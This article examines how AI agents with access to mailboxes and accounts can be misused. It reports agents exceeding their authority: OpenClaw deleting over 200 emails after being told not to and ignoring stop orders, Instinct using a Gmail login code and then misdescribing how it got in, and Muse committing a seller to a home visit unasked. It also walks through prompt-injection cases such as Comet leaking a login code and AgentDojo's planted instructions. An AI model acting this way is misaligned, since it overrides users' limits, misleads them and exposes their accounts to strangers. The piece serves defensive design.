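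But Meta has an interest in calling this an ordinary bug, and its explanation leaves out the decision to let a chat with an unidentified person lead to a password reset with so few checks. Khaleej Times reports that Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". 404 Media considers it extremely risky to give a chatbot critical functions at all. On this view, a conversational system should not be able to hand over accounts, because someone will eventually talk it into giving one to the wrong person.

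That last point also applies to people. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the assistant to human support staff, whom attackers have long persuaded to let them into other people's accounts. Replacing the assistant with a call centre would leave much of the problem in place, and many owners would go back to waiting weeks for help. The critics have a good case against deciding who owns an account through a conversation, but a much weaker one against letting someone *begin* a recovery by talking to software.

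An ownership check that runs outside the conversation addresses both the fault Meta identified and the one the critics identified. The assistant can request a reset, but the service's own code decides whether the evidence is good enough, and nothing said in the chat can change that decision. This supplies the check that Meta says failed, and it means an attacker who persuades the assistant gains only a reset request. The attack offers some support for this arrangement, because the login system required a second factor regardless of what the assistant had done, and Meta says that requirement held.

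AI Village describes three ways to build such a check. The assistant can start the ordinary recovery process, which sends a message to the address already on file. The function that changes the account can instead require a secret token that the owner received at the verified address and the assistant never saw. The third way, which the author prefers, is to put a policy layer (a separate program that applies fixed rules) between the assistant and all of its tools. The first two still let a stranger flood an owner with verification messages unless the service limits them. The policy layer fails if somebody marks a dangerous action as safe, and it might also check ownership of the account named in one field while the tool acts on an account named in another.

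The check also has to test whether the person asking is the account holder. In the demonstrations, Instagram sent a verification code and asked for it back, but it sent the code to the address the attacker had just supplied, so a correct answer showed only that the attacker could read email sent there. Under NIST's rules, services may send recovery codes only to addresses that the holder confirmed before the problem arose. The rules allow other methods, including a conversation with a support agent, but only if the service has analysed the risks and documented the method.

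### BodySnatcher

A similar mistake occurred outside account recovery in ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use for jobs such as IT support. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. ServiceNow let people talk to its assistant through outside chat programs and linked each person to their ServiceNow account. For some connections, the linking step relied on a secret that was the same for every customer, then accepted an email address as proof of identity. Someone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could instruct an AI agent as that administrator. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created a new account with full powers.

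Instagram's system accepted a stranger's email address as the account owner's, while ServiceNow's treated a stranger who knew the owner's email address as the owner. ServiceNow's agent asked for confirmation before it created the account, but the impostor could reply in the administrator's name. Costello writes that requiring a second factor at the linking step would have stopped the attack.

His account also partly supports Meta's critics. He thought the impersonation was a fairly minor risk until he found that an impersonator could reach an agent able to create records anywhere in the system. When an agent is that powerful, a modest mistake about identity can give an attacker control of a whole organisation's data, which is a reason to limit the agent's powers even where the checks seem sound. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so its description of the flaw as the most severe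 AI-driven vulnerability yet found deserves some caution. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known case of anyone exploiting it.

### Owners who cannot pass the check

Before relaunching its tool, Meta promised that no reset would begin until it had compared the requester's email address with the account's existing information. This should stop the attack of 2026, but it doesn't help owners who have also lost their mailbox, who need recovery most. Instagram's later process helps some of them by accepting a new address and sending the reset link there only after it has approved the requester's video. A new address is safe enough if the evidence of ownership comes first. However, some owners will fail this check or refuse it,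 and Infobae notes that a person who won't record the video may never get the account back.

Comparing addresses also does little to stop an agent that already reads the owner's mail, because the reset link would go to the right mailbox and the agent could open it there.

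## How access to a mailbox gives control of other accounts

A service that emails a reset link relies on only the account holder reading the mailbox. Once the account holder connects an agent to the mailbox, the agent can read it too, which affects every account that can be reset through it. The page where people approve the connection doesn't mention those accounts.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, describes connecting an agent to a mailbox as "practically giving it the keys to your digital life". He says the agent could reset the passwords for a person's banking and shopping accounts. His company benefits when people worry about this, but researchers have tested the idea on real websites. His claim is correct for shopping accounts but less well supported for bank accounts.

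### How many accounts a mailbox opens

In *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun examined the 500 most visited websites. They were able to open an account on 239 sites that also had a recovery procedure. On 213 of those 239 (89.1%), access to the registered mailbox was enough to set a new password.

Resetting a password does not always give access to the account. Twelve of the 213 sites also asked for a username that could not be found in the mailbox. Another seven challenged or blocked logins that looked unusual. The researchers tested for this by logging in from one computer every day for a week, then trying again three weeks later from what looked like a different country and browser. The mailbox alone was enough to get into accounts on the remaining 194 sites (81.1%). The paper's introduction and conclusion say that 92.5% of sites rely on email for resets, but its table shows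 that 97.1% accepted email as at least part of a recovery method and 89.1% accepted it alone.

For an agent that works in the account holder's own browser, 201 is a better figure than 194. The agent has the usual cookies and internet address, so a check for unusual logins may let it through. An agent that runs on a cloud computer looks more like the stranger in the test.

None of the six financial sites in the sample let anyone reset a password with email alone, and most of their recovery methods combined two or three kinds of proof. The sample left out most online banks because the researchers could not register with them. The results are therefore only weak evidence that access to a mailbox is not enough by itself to get into a bank account.

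*The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024. Where an account had no second factor, access to the mailbox was enough to get in on 44 of 49 sites (89.8%). The researchers assumed that the intruder knew the username, and they ignored checks for unusual logins, so the result is best compared with the 89.1% from 2018. The sample is small, but it suggests that large websites depend on email about as much as they did in 2018.

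A second factor made a large difference. With one switched on, the mailbox alone opened accounts on only 6 of the 33 sites that offered it. These six had combined their login and reset rules badly. Suppose a site asks for a password and an emailed code at login, but will also reset the password by email. Write X for access to the account, P for the password, E for the mailbox, ∧ for "and", and ⇐ for "follows from":

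X ⇐ P ∧ E and P ⇐ E, therefore X ⇐ E

The mailbox supplies the code directly and the password by way of a reset, so the two factors amount to one.

On 18 of the 33 sites, access to the email account was enough to reset the password even when a second factor was turned on. On 12 of those 18, someone with access only to the mailbox could change the password but not log in, as with the protected Instagram accounts.

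An agent on a phone may read text messages as well as mail. The access rules that Wang and colleagues list imply that an agent with both could get into accounts on 25 of the 33 sites.

Even the figure of six is probably too low, because the researchers tested what happens when a user forgets a password, not when a user loses the second factor. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the second situation on 71 websites and found that many let a user with access to the registered email address get round or switch off the second factor. Wang and colleagues report that email alone could recover 52.1% of these accounts.

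### Account access graphs

These percentages describe websites, but someone deciding what to connect needs to know which of their own accounts give access to others. An account access graph is a way to work this out. Hammann and others introduced the method in 2019, and *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) used it to study the accounts of 20 people.

The graph has a point for each account, device and credential, and arrows run from the things needed for access to the thing they open. Arrows of the same colour are all needed together, and each colour is an alternative way to get access. The graph thus shows which sets of things are enough to enter each account, such as a password alone or a password plus a phone.

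In the paper's example, a phone unlocks with either a fingerprint or a PIN. The owner's mail account opens with a password, but if the owner forgets the password, the mail service will accept a code sent by text message instead. The phone shows the full text of messages on its lock screen, so anyone who picks it up can recover the mail account without a fingerprint, PIN or password.

Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor, meaning that a particular attacker can get in through a recovery method but not through the ordinary login. A thief who steals the phone has a backdoor into the mail account, while one who steals the password can log in normally. A backdoor into the mailbox is also a backdoor into any account the mailbox can recover. The same analysis applies to an agent that isn't an attacker, because it depends only on what the agent has access to at the start.

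The people in the study were often unaware of how their accounts were connected, and they underestimated the importance of the most critical ones. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is. But a person who doesn't know that their mailbox gives access to their online shop account can't have considered that account when they connected an agent to the mailbox.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses these graphs to score the security of real accounts. A way in that needs several things gets the score of the hardest one to obtain, because an intruder must obtain them all. An account with several ways in gets the score of the easiest:

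score of an account = the minimum, over all ways in, of the maximum score among the things that way requires

If the password for a shop account scores 5 for security and the mailbox that can reset it scores 2, the account scores 2, because its score is the lowest among all the ways in. A stronger password or an additional, more secure login method would not raise that score while the mailbox can still reset the password. For an account holder worried about an agent connected to the mailbox, the mailbox should score zero, because the agent already has access to it.

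### A worked example with eight accounts

Suppose a person has eight accounts and connects an agent to the first mailbox. The agent can also use a web browser but knows none of the passwords, so it could get into the other accounts only by the routes below.

| Account | What suffices to get in |
|---|---|
| First mailbox | The agent already reads it |
| Shop | A reset link sent to the first mailbox |
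| Health tracker | A reset link sent to the first mailbox |
| Domain registrar | A reset link sent to the first mailbox |
| Second mailbox | Control of the domain registrar account |
| Newsletter tool | A reset link sent to the second mailbox |
| Bank | A reset link sent to the first mailbox and a code sent to the phone |
| Photos | A passkey |

A domain registrar is a company through which people rent an internet name, called a domain, for a website or email addresses. The second mailbox uses an address at the person's own domain, so anyone with access to the registrar account can redirect mail sent to that address, even if a different company runs the mailbox.

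To find the agent's reach, start with what it has and add every account that this suffices to enter. Then do the same with the enlarged list, and stop when a round adds nothing. Write R₀ for the starting list and Rₖ for the list after k rounds:

R₀ = {first mailbox}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every account for which Rₖ contains a sufficient set

1. The first round adds the shop, the health tracker and the registrar.
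2. The second adds the second mailbox, which the registrar controls.
3. The third adds the newsletter tool.
4. The fourth adds nothing. The bank still needs the phone code and the photos still need the passkey.

The agent reaches six of the eight accounts, including the mailbox it started with. The procedure always ends, because each round either adds an account or is the last. Small changes in the set-up affect the result considerably.

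| Set-up | Accounts reached | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First mailbox and a browser | First mailbox, shop, health tracker, registrar, second mailbox, newsletter tool | 6 |
| The agent also reads phone codes | The same six and the bank | 7 |
| As in the first row, but the registrar's reset also needs an authenticator app that the agent cannot use | First mailbox, shop, health tracker | 3 |
| As in the first row, but something withholds reset links and codes from the agent | First mailbox | 1 |

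Protecting the registrar removes three accounts from the list, while the same protection on the shop would remove only the shop. Few people would guess this, since most log in to a registrar about once a year. The number of accounts doesn't measure their value, though, as the increase from six to seven adds the bank.

Six is also an upper limit rather than a forecast. The agent may never ask for a reset link, and a well-trained one usually won't. The calculation excludes good behaviour by design, as Miller's bounds do.

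The simple rule is also limited because its list only grows, while real resets also take access away. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the method to cover changes over time, as people use one route and then add or remove others. If the agent resets the shop's password and then replaces the recovery address there, its access to the shop no longer depends on the mailbox. Disconnecting the mailbox would then stop the agent from reaching anything new through it, but would not return the shop account to its owner.

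### Reading mail without a browser

The example works only if the agent has a browser. An agent that can only read messages cannot request a reset link, open it or submit a new password. In the example, it would have access to only one account, although it would see every reset link that arrived. Warnings such as Bhargava's tend to omit this condition, which makes them too strong for an agent that only summarises mail.

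Popular products don't meet the condition, however. Muse has both a browser and a connection to the person's mail. So does Instinct, a personal assistant that people instruct by text message, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*.

A read-only agent without a browser is also less safe if what it reads can leak. An outsider can ask a service to send a reset link to someone else's mailbox, and then needs only the link to finish the reset. The agent could supply it by repeating the link somewhere the outsider can see. Together, they can reach the same six accounts as the agent with a browser, which neither could do alone.

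The settings that matter are therefore the ones that let the agent send information out. An agent can obviously leak a code by sending mail or posting a comment. Less obviously, it can leak one by fetching a web address, because the address can contain information that whoever runs the site will see. Expiry helps a little, since a link leaked a week late usually no longer works, but an assistant that checks the mailbox all day will read the link within minutes of its arrival.

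### The Instinct and Comet cases

Business Insider reported that Instinct got into an account on Luma, a site for organising events, by using a login code it had read in Gmail. The agent then incorrectly described how it had got in.

Instinct used a credential, which is less serious than the password change that a Meta employee blamed on Hatch. Whether Instinct had authority to do so depends on what the user had asked it to do. If the task required being logged in to Luma, the request may have authorized the login and perhaps the use of the code. Connecting Gmail would not have authorized this, because people connect a mailbox so that an agent can help with their mail.

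The wrong explanation is more troubling. A user who asks an agent how it got into an account is trying to find out what it can reach, and may use the answer to decide whether to disconnect something. A language model can mislead the user with a false explanation without intending to. The mail service's records would be more reliable, although they may show only that the agent opened a message.

An agent can instead ask the user for the login code, as Instinct apparently does at times. Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software, describes the agent texting the user when a site requests a code, then entering the user's reply. This takes a few seconds of the user's time, but the user knows about the login as it happens and can refuse.

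Revoking an agent's access to a mailbox may not end the exposure. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports complaints from people who tried the product that it kept and summarised their email after they had revoked its access. A login code in a retained email soon expires, but saved recovery codes remain usable until somebody replaces them.

Unlike the Luma case, the demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, involves an attacker. The browser company Brave published it in August 2025. A user asked Comet, the Perplexity browser that Amazon later sued over, to summarise a web page on which a stranger had hidden instructions. Comet followed the instructions. It used the user's open sessions to find their email address and get a login code from Gmail, then published both where the stranger could read them. With these, the stranger could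 take over the user's Perplexity account.

The person had authorised a summary of one page, but Comet used their access to a Perplexity account, a mailbox and the site where it published the results, all for someone else's benefit. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. It also shows why letting an agent read a mailbox is dangerous, since the stranger obtained information from it without having to access it directly.

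Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity in July. According to Brave, the first fix was incomplete, and a later one seemed to work when Brave tested it in mid-August. After publication, Brave added that the flaw was still not fully fixed and that it had reported it again. Brave makes a competing browser, and this was a demonstration, not an attack on a real user. Still, a flaw that remains after a first fix is unlikely to be a simple coding mistake. Brave mainly recommended that browsers separate the user's request from the content of web pages, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this inside a language model.

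### Tests with planted instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) measures how often agents follow instructions planted in the material they read. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office mailbox and a bank account. Several of the planted instructions concern a security code in the user's mail. One is to send the code to a stranger, and another is to send it and also delete the message so that the user doesn't see it. In the original results, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced this to about 8%.

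Those models are long out of date, and the attacks were not very strong even then. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, ran AgentDojo against a newer Claude model with attacks designed for that model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across a set of harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. Attacks on a mailbox are easy to repeat because anyone can send it another message.

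Models have since improved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 1% of the time in its own browser tests, which the company still called a meaningful risk. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 81% because the tests differ, and Anthropic has an interest in its own model scoring well. The trend is encouraging, but all six accounts remain at risk even if attacks rarely succeed.

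### Withholding codes and reset links

Meta says that if people connect their email, Muse "ignores one-time codes and password-reset links". In the worked example, ignoring these would reduce the number of accounts the agent could reach from six to one, more than any other change considered there. This is the right goal, since the agent keeps nearly everything that makes a mailbox useful.

How much protection this gives depends on what "ignores" means, which Meta's announcement does not explain. Software might remove these messages before the model sees them, in which case the model could not reveal or use them, whatever a stranger's email told it to do. Or the model might read them but be trained to disregard them. The tests with planted instructions measure how reliably models follow that kind of training.

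A filter can remove only the messages it recognises as giving access to an account. Codes arrive in many languages and sometimes inside an image. A link labelled "view your booking" may log in whoever opens it. The account holder may have emailed themselves a list of recovery codes years ago, which does not look like a message from a service. A filter on the mail connection may also have no effect if the agent opens the mailbox in its own browser.

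Some accounts can also be accessed without an email. Of the 239 sites that Li and colleagues examined, 136 let people log in with an account they held elsewhere, most often Facebook or Google. If the agent's browser is logged in to Google, it may be able to enter such a site with a click or two. Filtering the mailbox would not prevent this, because no code or link passes through it.

Li and colleagues proposed a different kind of filter, years before chatbots were connected to email. The service sending a recovery email labels it, and the mail provider then delivers a link in place of the contents. To see the original, the reader must pass a second check, such as entering a code sent by text message. The researchers estimated from a few everyday mailboxes that recovery messages make up about 0.4% of mail, so people would seldom notice the extra step.

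This has two advantages over a filter in the agent's software. The provider does not have to guess which messages are sensitive, because the sender has labelled them, and the check applies however the agent accesses the mailbox. But it works only if both the sending service and the mail provider take part, because unlabelled mail arrives as usual. The agent must also be unable to pass the second check, so the check can't use text messages if the agent can read the person's phone.

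### Scopes, separate mailboxes and passkeys

Meta says that people can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. This prevents the agent from leaking a code by email. It does not prevent the agent from completing a password reset in its browser, because the agent only needs to read the reset email to do that.

Google offers a still narrower Gmail scope that lets a program read the headers and labels of messages but not their text. An agent with this scope could not open a reset link, but it could still see login codes that some services put in subject lines. Without the text, it could hardly summarise anyone's mail. No Gmail scope excludes only login codes, or limits access to messages from one sender, such as the user's airline.

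Giving the agent a separate mailbox avoids this problem. The account holder forwards the messages they want help with, and no important account uses the new address for recovery. In the example, the agent would then control its own mailbox but none of the eight accounts. This suits errands such as chasing a refund, but it is a poor fit for an agent that is supposed to notice what matters in the main inbox. An account holder who gets tired of choosing messages and forwards everything will also forward the reset links. If the agent opens new accounts with its own mailbox, the account holder may depend on that mailbox to recover them.

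The account holder can instead leave the agent in the everyday mailbox and move the recovery addresses to one it never sees. This protects every account the person remembers to move, but it makes them rely on a mailbox they rarely open and might lose without noticing. Radomirović observes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that some links between accounts have made takeovers possible, while the lack of others has locked people out of accounts they needed. An authenticator app on the registrar account can also lock the person out if they lose the phone it runs on.

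A passkey keeps the agent out of the photo account in the example, but that account is unusual. Wang and colleagues found no website that relied on passkeys alone. The sites that accepted passkeys also offered other ways to log in, and under the scoring rule, adding another way in cannot make an account safer. People who adopt a passkey but leave the emailed reset in place can log in more conveniently, but they remain just as exposed to anyone who reads their mail.

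Rao and Sonkeri (2025) also note in *Lost & Found* that the industry has moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys for login, while recovery still relies on email and text messages. They tested 22 popular websites and found at least one weakness in how each handled recovery. Synchronised passkeys are only as safe as the account that stores the copies. If the agent reads that account's mailbox, the safety of the passkeys depends heavily on how the provider handles account recovery.

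Based on the available measurements, an ordinary second factor protects accounts that offer one better than any of these measures. Access to the mailbox alone was enough to open accounts at 44 of 49 sites without a second factor, but at only 6 of 33 with one. The factor must be one the agent cannot read, which the account holder can arrange. The service must also ask for it when someone resets the password or claims to have lost the factor, and the account holder has no say in that.

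### Permission to read someone's mail

These measures limit what an agent can do with a mailbox, but they do not establish what the account holder agreed to by connecting it. A similar question arises in American law when one person manages another's affairs, and the law treats the contents of messages as a special case.

The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model statute that most states have adopted, covers fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for another, such as an executor or someone who holds a power of attorney). General authority under a power of attorney can be enough to obtain a catalogue of the principal's messages, which shows whom the principal wrote to and when. Obtaining the contents requires a document that expressly grants authority over them. After the user's death, an executor generally needs proof that the user consented to disclosure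 of the contents.

The Act's drafters wanted to protect privacy and to fit a federal statute that restricts what mail providers may disclose; they were not thinking about reset links. The Act also sets out when companies must hand over data to human fiduciaries, and does not address software that a living person connects with a click. The comparison supports the modest point that authority to run someone's affairs need not include authority to read their mail. An account holder who approves a read scope has arguably given express consent to reading, so the agent may be better placed on that point than many executors.

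Permission to read a mailbox does not imply permission to use what the agent reads there to enter other accounts. Under the Act, a fiduciary may not use authority over a user's digital assets to impersonate the user. An executor entitled to read a dead man's mail could find a reset link for his account with a shop, but would have to approach the shop as his executor. An agent that follows the link presents itself to the shop as the account holder.

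## When a user's approval counts

An account holder can permit an agent to do most of the things described so far, from reading a login code to setting a new password, often with one word or by pressing a button marked "Allow" or "Approve". But this approval does not always grant the authority that the agent goes on to use. The user may have misunderstood the request, the account may belong to somebody else, or the agent may have already acted.

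### What a yes needs

A user's approval that meets five conditions gives an agent the account holder's authority for an act. The service may still object to the act.

1. It comes from the account holder, or from someone the account holder has put in charge of such decisions.
2. It names the act and the account.
3. It comes before the act.
4. The person could have refused, and a refusal would have stopped the act.
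5. The agent neither worded the question nor answered it.

Suppose an agent asks to replace the recovery phone number on a woman's email account, and the request appears on a tablet her whole family uses. Her son taps "Allow" to get back to his game. The tap is real and comes from a device the software recognises, but the woman has not approved the change. The administrator in the BodySnatcher demonstration had not given approval either.

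The second condition is not met when a man tells his agent to "fix my login" for a health-tracking site and the agent resets the password. The cause may be a mistyped email address or an outage, neither of which calls for a new password. His request authorises the agent to find out what is wrong. If the agent then asks whether to set a new password for that account, a yes is enough. He doesn't need to know how a reset works, only that the old password will stop working and where he will find the new one.

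An agent might instead change the password first and ask for approval afterwards. In agency law, section 4.01 of the Restatement allows a principal to ratify an earlier act, which then has the same effect as if the agent had had authority all along. Section 4.06 protects a principal who ratifies without knowing the important facts. Ratification helps determine who is bound by the result, but it doesn't entitle an agent to act in the hope of getting it. By the time the agent asks, the user can no longer prevent the change by refusing.

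An agent would fail the fourth condition if it treated ten minutes of silence as consent while the account holder was on a plane, or if it repeated the request every few minutes until she gave in. In neither case has she decided to let anyone in. Thieves already send repeated login requests to people's phones, because some owners eventually tap "yes" to stop the notifications.

### Who asks and who answers

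If a confirmation appears in a browser that an agent operates, the agent can click "Allow" itself. An agent that manages the account holder's mailbox can also answer an email asking whether they made a change. In either case, no human has approved the action, even if the service records an approval.

It is less clear whether the agent may word the question itself. Human assistants do this all the time, and an owner who says yes to "Shall I have the locks changed?" has agreed to new locks. An account holder who says yes to a model's question has agreed just as much, as long as the question is accurate. But the account holder usually has no way to check, and models do misdescribe their own actions, as Instinct did when it explained how it had got into Luma.

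Prompt injection can make a request for approval misleading. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to replace an account's recovery address with a thief's. The instructions can also make the agent ask, "May I refresh your security settings?" The question looks harmless, so the user says yes, and the agent changes the address. If the model receives the user's answer as ordinary text, it may also mistake other text for approval, such as a yes in the email or in the user's reply about something else.

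The request for approval should therefore reach the user without passing through the model. A separate program can hold the proposed operation and write the request from its contents, naming the account, the change and the new value. It shows the request on a screen the agent cannot control. If the user approves, the program releases only that operation, so the agent can't get approval for one recovery address and then submit a different one.

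This works best where a service offers "change the recovery address" as a separate operation. In a browser, the program may detect only a click on a button and have to infer the click's effect from the page. A question built from raw technical details can be accurate but unreadable. A fixed sentence such as "Replace the recovery address on your mail account with this one" is easy to understand, and the model doesn't need to rewrite it.

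### One act, a class of acts, or a goal

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask before every act, and for the user to see each purchase or password change and decide whether to allow it. This is slow, so most products let users approve a class of acts in advance, and nearly all of them accept a general instruction that sets a goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it.

A user's advance approval of a class of acts can be valid. It meets the third condition, and it meets the second as long as the act plainly belongs to the class. Problems arise when the class is wider than the user realised.

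Matt Robb listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and turned on Meta's Muse AI to help. He entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026). Muse negotiated with a buyer, gave him the address and arranged a visit. Robb says it did this without asking or telling him. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and found nobody home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports, based on Robb's screenshots, that an automated message at 9:27 told the buyer, "Yep, I'm here!"

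Robb had supplied the address for buyers to use, so giving it to a buyer who had agreed on a price was arguably within what he approved. Committing him to be at home that evening was a different act, even though Muse did it only by sending replies. A message can disclose a secret, accept a price or make a promise, and permission to send messages doesn't specify which of these is allowed. Permission to use a browser is just as unspecific, because an agent can change a password by clicking and typing. The story comes from Robb, and Mint points out that only a log or an explanation from Meta could show why Muse acted as if it had approval. Meta told reporters it was looking into the case.

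A test by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, is a better example of approval in advance. An AI agent bought pizzas from Papa John's under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. According to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), the mandate capped spending per transaction and per month, and the agent received no security details for the account. If the agent had misread the order, the customer would have lost no more than the limit they had chosen.

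Permission to spend money can be limited to an amount, but permission to change passwords needs other limits. The account holder can name the account, the occasion, the place where the new password goes and the date on which the permission ends. "Until December, whenever the expenses system demands a new password, set one and save it in my password manager" is a sound standing approval. "Manage my passwords" is too vague, because it might cover many other acts as well as this one.

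A general instruction such as "keep my accounts safe" leaves even more to the agent's judgement. It authorises the agent to look for problems and report them, but hardly to decide who can access the accounts. Anthropic describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing rather than acting on an assumption. The company also recognises that an agent loses most of its usefulness if it stops at every possible question. This training makes the agent more likely to guess well when an instruction doesn't cover a situation, but it doesn't expand what the user has authorised.

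### What developers say they will ask about

Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, users can give permission in advance instead of each time, and choose how long it lasts. Meta says that "each yes covers only what you approved". Permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel determines whether an action that Muse proposes is allowed, blocked or referred to the user.

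Meta doesn't say in its launch announcement or its British one which class a password change belongs to. Read literally, the British rules let a user allow it in advance, since it is not a purchase. It would be strange if Muse needed new approval for every purchase, however small, but could change passwords for a month on a single approval. Meta (2026) also promises that Muse will check before "sensitive actions", with emails and purchases as examples, and a password change is surely at least as sensitive as an email, so Muse may well ask first. The promise that Muse will ignore reset links in connected email should stop it from changing passwords that way, but it could still use the settings page of a site where it is already logged in. After the complaint about Hatch, Meta could usefully state the rule.

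Claude's users can choose to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Anthropic gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve each invitation it sends. Anthropic says that its programming agent, Claude Code, can by default read the files in its directory without asking but needs permission to modify code or systems, and that users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

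Requiring approval for changes but not for reading works better for a calendar than for a mailbox, because an agent could read a login code in the mailbox without asking. Letting users set approval for each action also depends on how the tool divides its actions. If a browser tool offers only "click" and "type", the user cannot set a separate rule for password changes.

When OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, it said the agent would hand the browser to the user whenever a site asked for a password. Google said in December 2025 that Chrome's agent would ask before signing in with a saved password. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, but handing over the browser is still a good idea and would also work for password changes. The agent could find the right page and let the account holder choose the new password, which would leave no doubt that the account holder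 had approved the change.

### Summer Yue's inbox

A rule that an agent must ask first can be an instruction to the model or a restriction on what the model's actions can accomplish. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, learned the difference in February 2026. She had been trying the agent program OpenClaw on a small test inbox. It worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

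Yue then connected the agent to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots, which show her ordering it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test, and Ahmed (2026) mentions "compaction effects" in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. When a conversation exceeds the amount of text a language model can take in at once, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary (compaction), and the model no longer sees any instruction the summary leaves out. The weeks of success in the test therefore revealed little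 about how the instruction would hold up in the real inbox, because the test had never involved as much text.

Yue's agent had no authority to delete anything because she had explicitly withheld it, but she had no way to enforce that limit. In a comment under the Krebs article, Josh Devon, who works on controls for OpenClaw, argues that an agent will treat a request to confirm as a suggestion if deleting the inbox looks like the quickest way to its goal. But if compaction was the cause, the model may never have weighed her instruction against anything, and a more obedient model could have failed in the same way.

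Devon's remedy, which fits either explanation, is to check each action when the agent attempts it and block it if the rules forbid it. Microsoft similarly advises developers that instructions in a prompt don't guarantee how an agent will behave, and that an agent can easily bypass controls it can influence.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for people who build agents, includes a working example of such a check. A program receives an expense claim, confirms that the amount is valid and then waits up to seven days for a person to approve it. The later steps cannot run without that approval. The wait is part of the code, so it happens even if a model fails to ask. If Yue's mail connection had held deletions in this way, they would have queued for approval instead of emptying the folder, even after the instruction was forgotten.

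The check's usefulness depends on what the person is shown when asked to approve. If a developer copied the progress message in Cloudflare's example unchanged, people would see the amount of the claim but not who would receive the money. The check must also cover every route to the same result, including a browser in which the agent can open the mailbox.

Telling an agent to stop raises the same problem as telling it to ask for approval, because both depend on the model following the instruction. Yue's orders to stop were just more messages to the program that was deleting her mail. A control that cuts off the agent's access at the mail service works no matter what the model is doing, but the user has to remember where to find it while their mail is being deleted.

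### Too many questions

A permission prompt that users can't skip protects them only if they consider it before answering. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most requests from a well-behaved agent are proper and a careful user should approve them.

The number is compatible with perfect vigilance and with none. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are improper. One user refuses all 10 and approves 930 of the other 990. Another approves all 10, along with 920 of the others. Both have approved 93%. More generally, write p for the share of requests that are improper, m for the share of improper requests that the user approves and h for the share of proper ones. The overall approval rate is then

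a = (1 − p)h + pm

When improper requests are rare, the overall approval rate stays close to the rate for proper requests, however often people approve improper ones. The approval rate for improper requests is the one that matters for safety. Measuring it would mean planting improper requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the planted ones people approve. The planted requests would also have to resemble real mistakes, because someone who rejects a request to empty their bank account may still approve a new recovery address.

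Reflexive approval is still a reasonable concern. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without thinking, and that this is why Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once a user has authorised them. This justifies asking less often about trivial things, but it is a weak reason to stop asking about passwords and recovery addresses, which most people change a few times a year at most. Users are more likely to pay attention to a rare request, provided it doesn't look exactly like the many others they have already approved that week.

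Approval also affects who takes the blame. Media Drum World warns Muse's British users that a buyer who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame the algorithm for something that goes wrong. If users approve prompts by reflex, a company could blame them instead. Meta says that Muse keeps a record of every permission its user has approved. That record could help settle a dispute over a changed password only if it preserved the question exactly as the user saw it.

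## Designing limits on what an agent can do to an account

Summer Yue told her agent to ask before doing anything to her inbox, but it deleted her mail without asking. A reliable limit needs a rule for each kind of action and programs outside the model that enforce the rule even when the model no longer takes it into account.

### A default for each act

Few people will write such rules themselves, so what an agent does will depend mostly on the defaults its developer chooses. The defaults in this table are a synthesis, and no company or standards body has adopted them as a set. "Allowed" means the agent may go ahead as part of its task. "Approval each time" means the account holder sees what the agent plans to do, and to which account, and approves it beforehand. "Left to the holder" means the agent may find the right page and explain it, but the account holder takes the step.

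| Act | Proposed default | Main reason |
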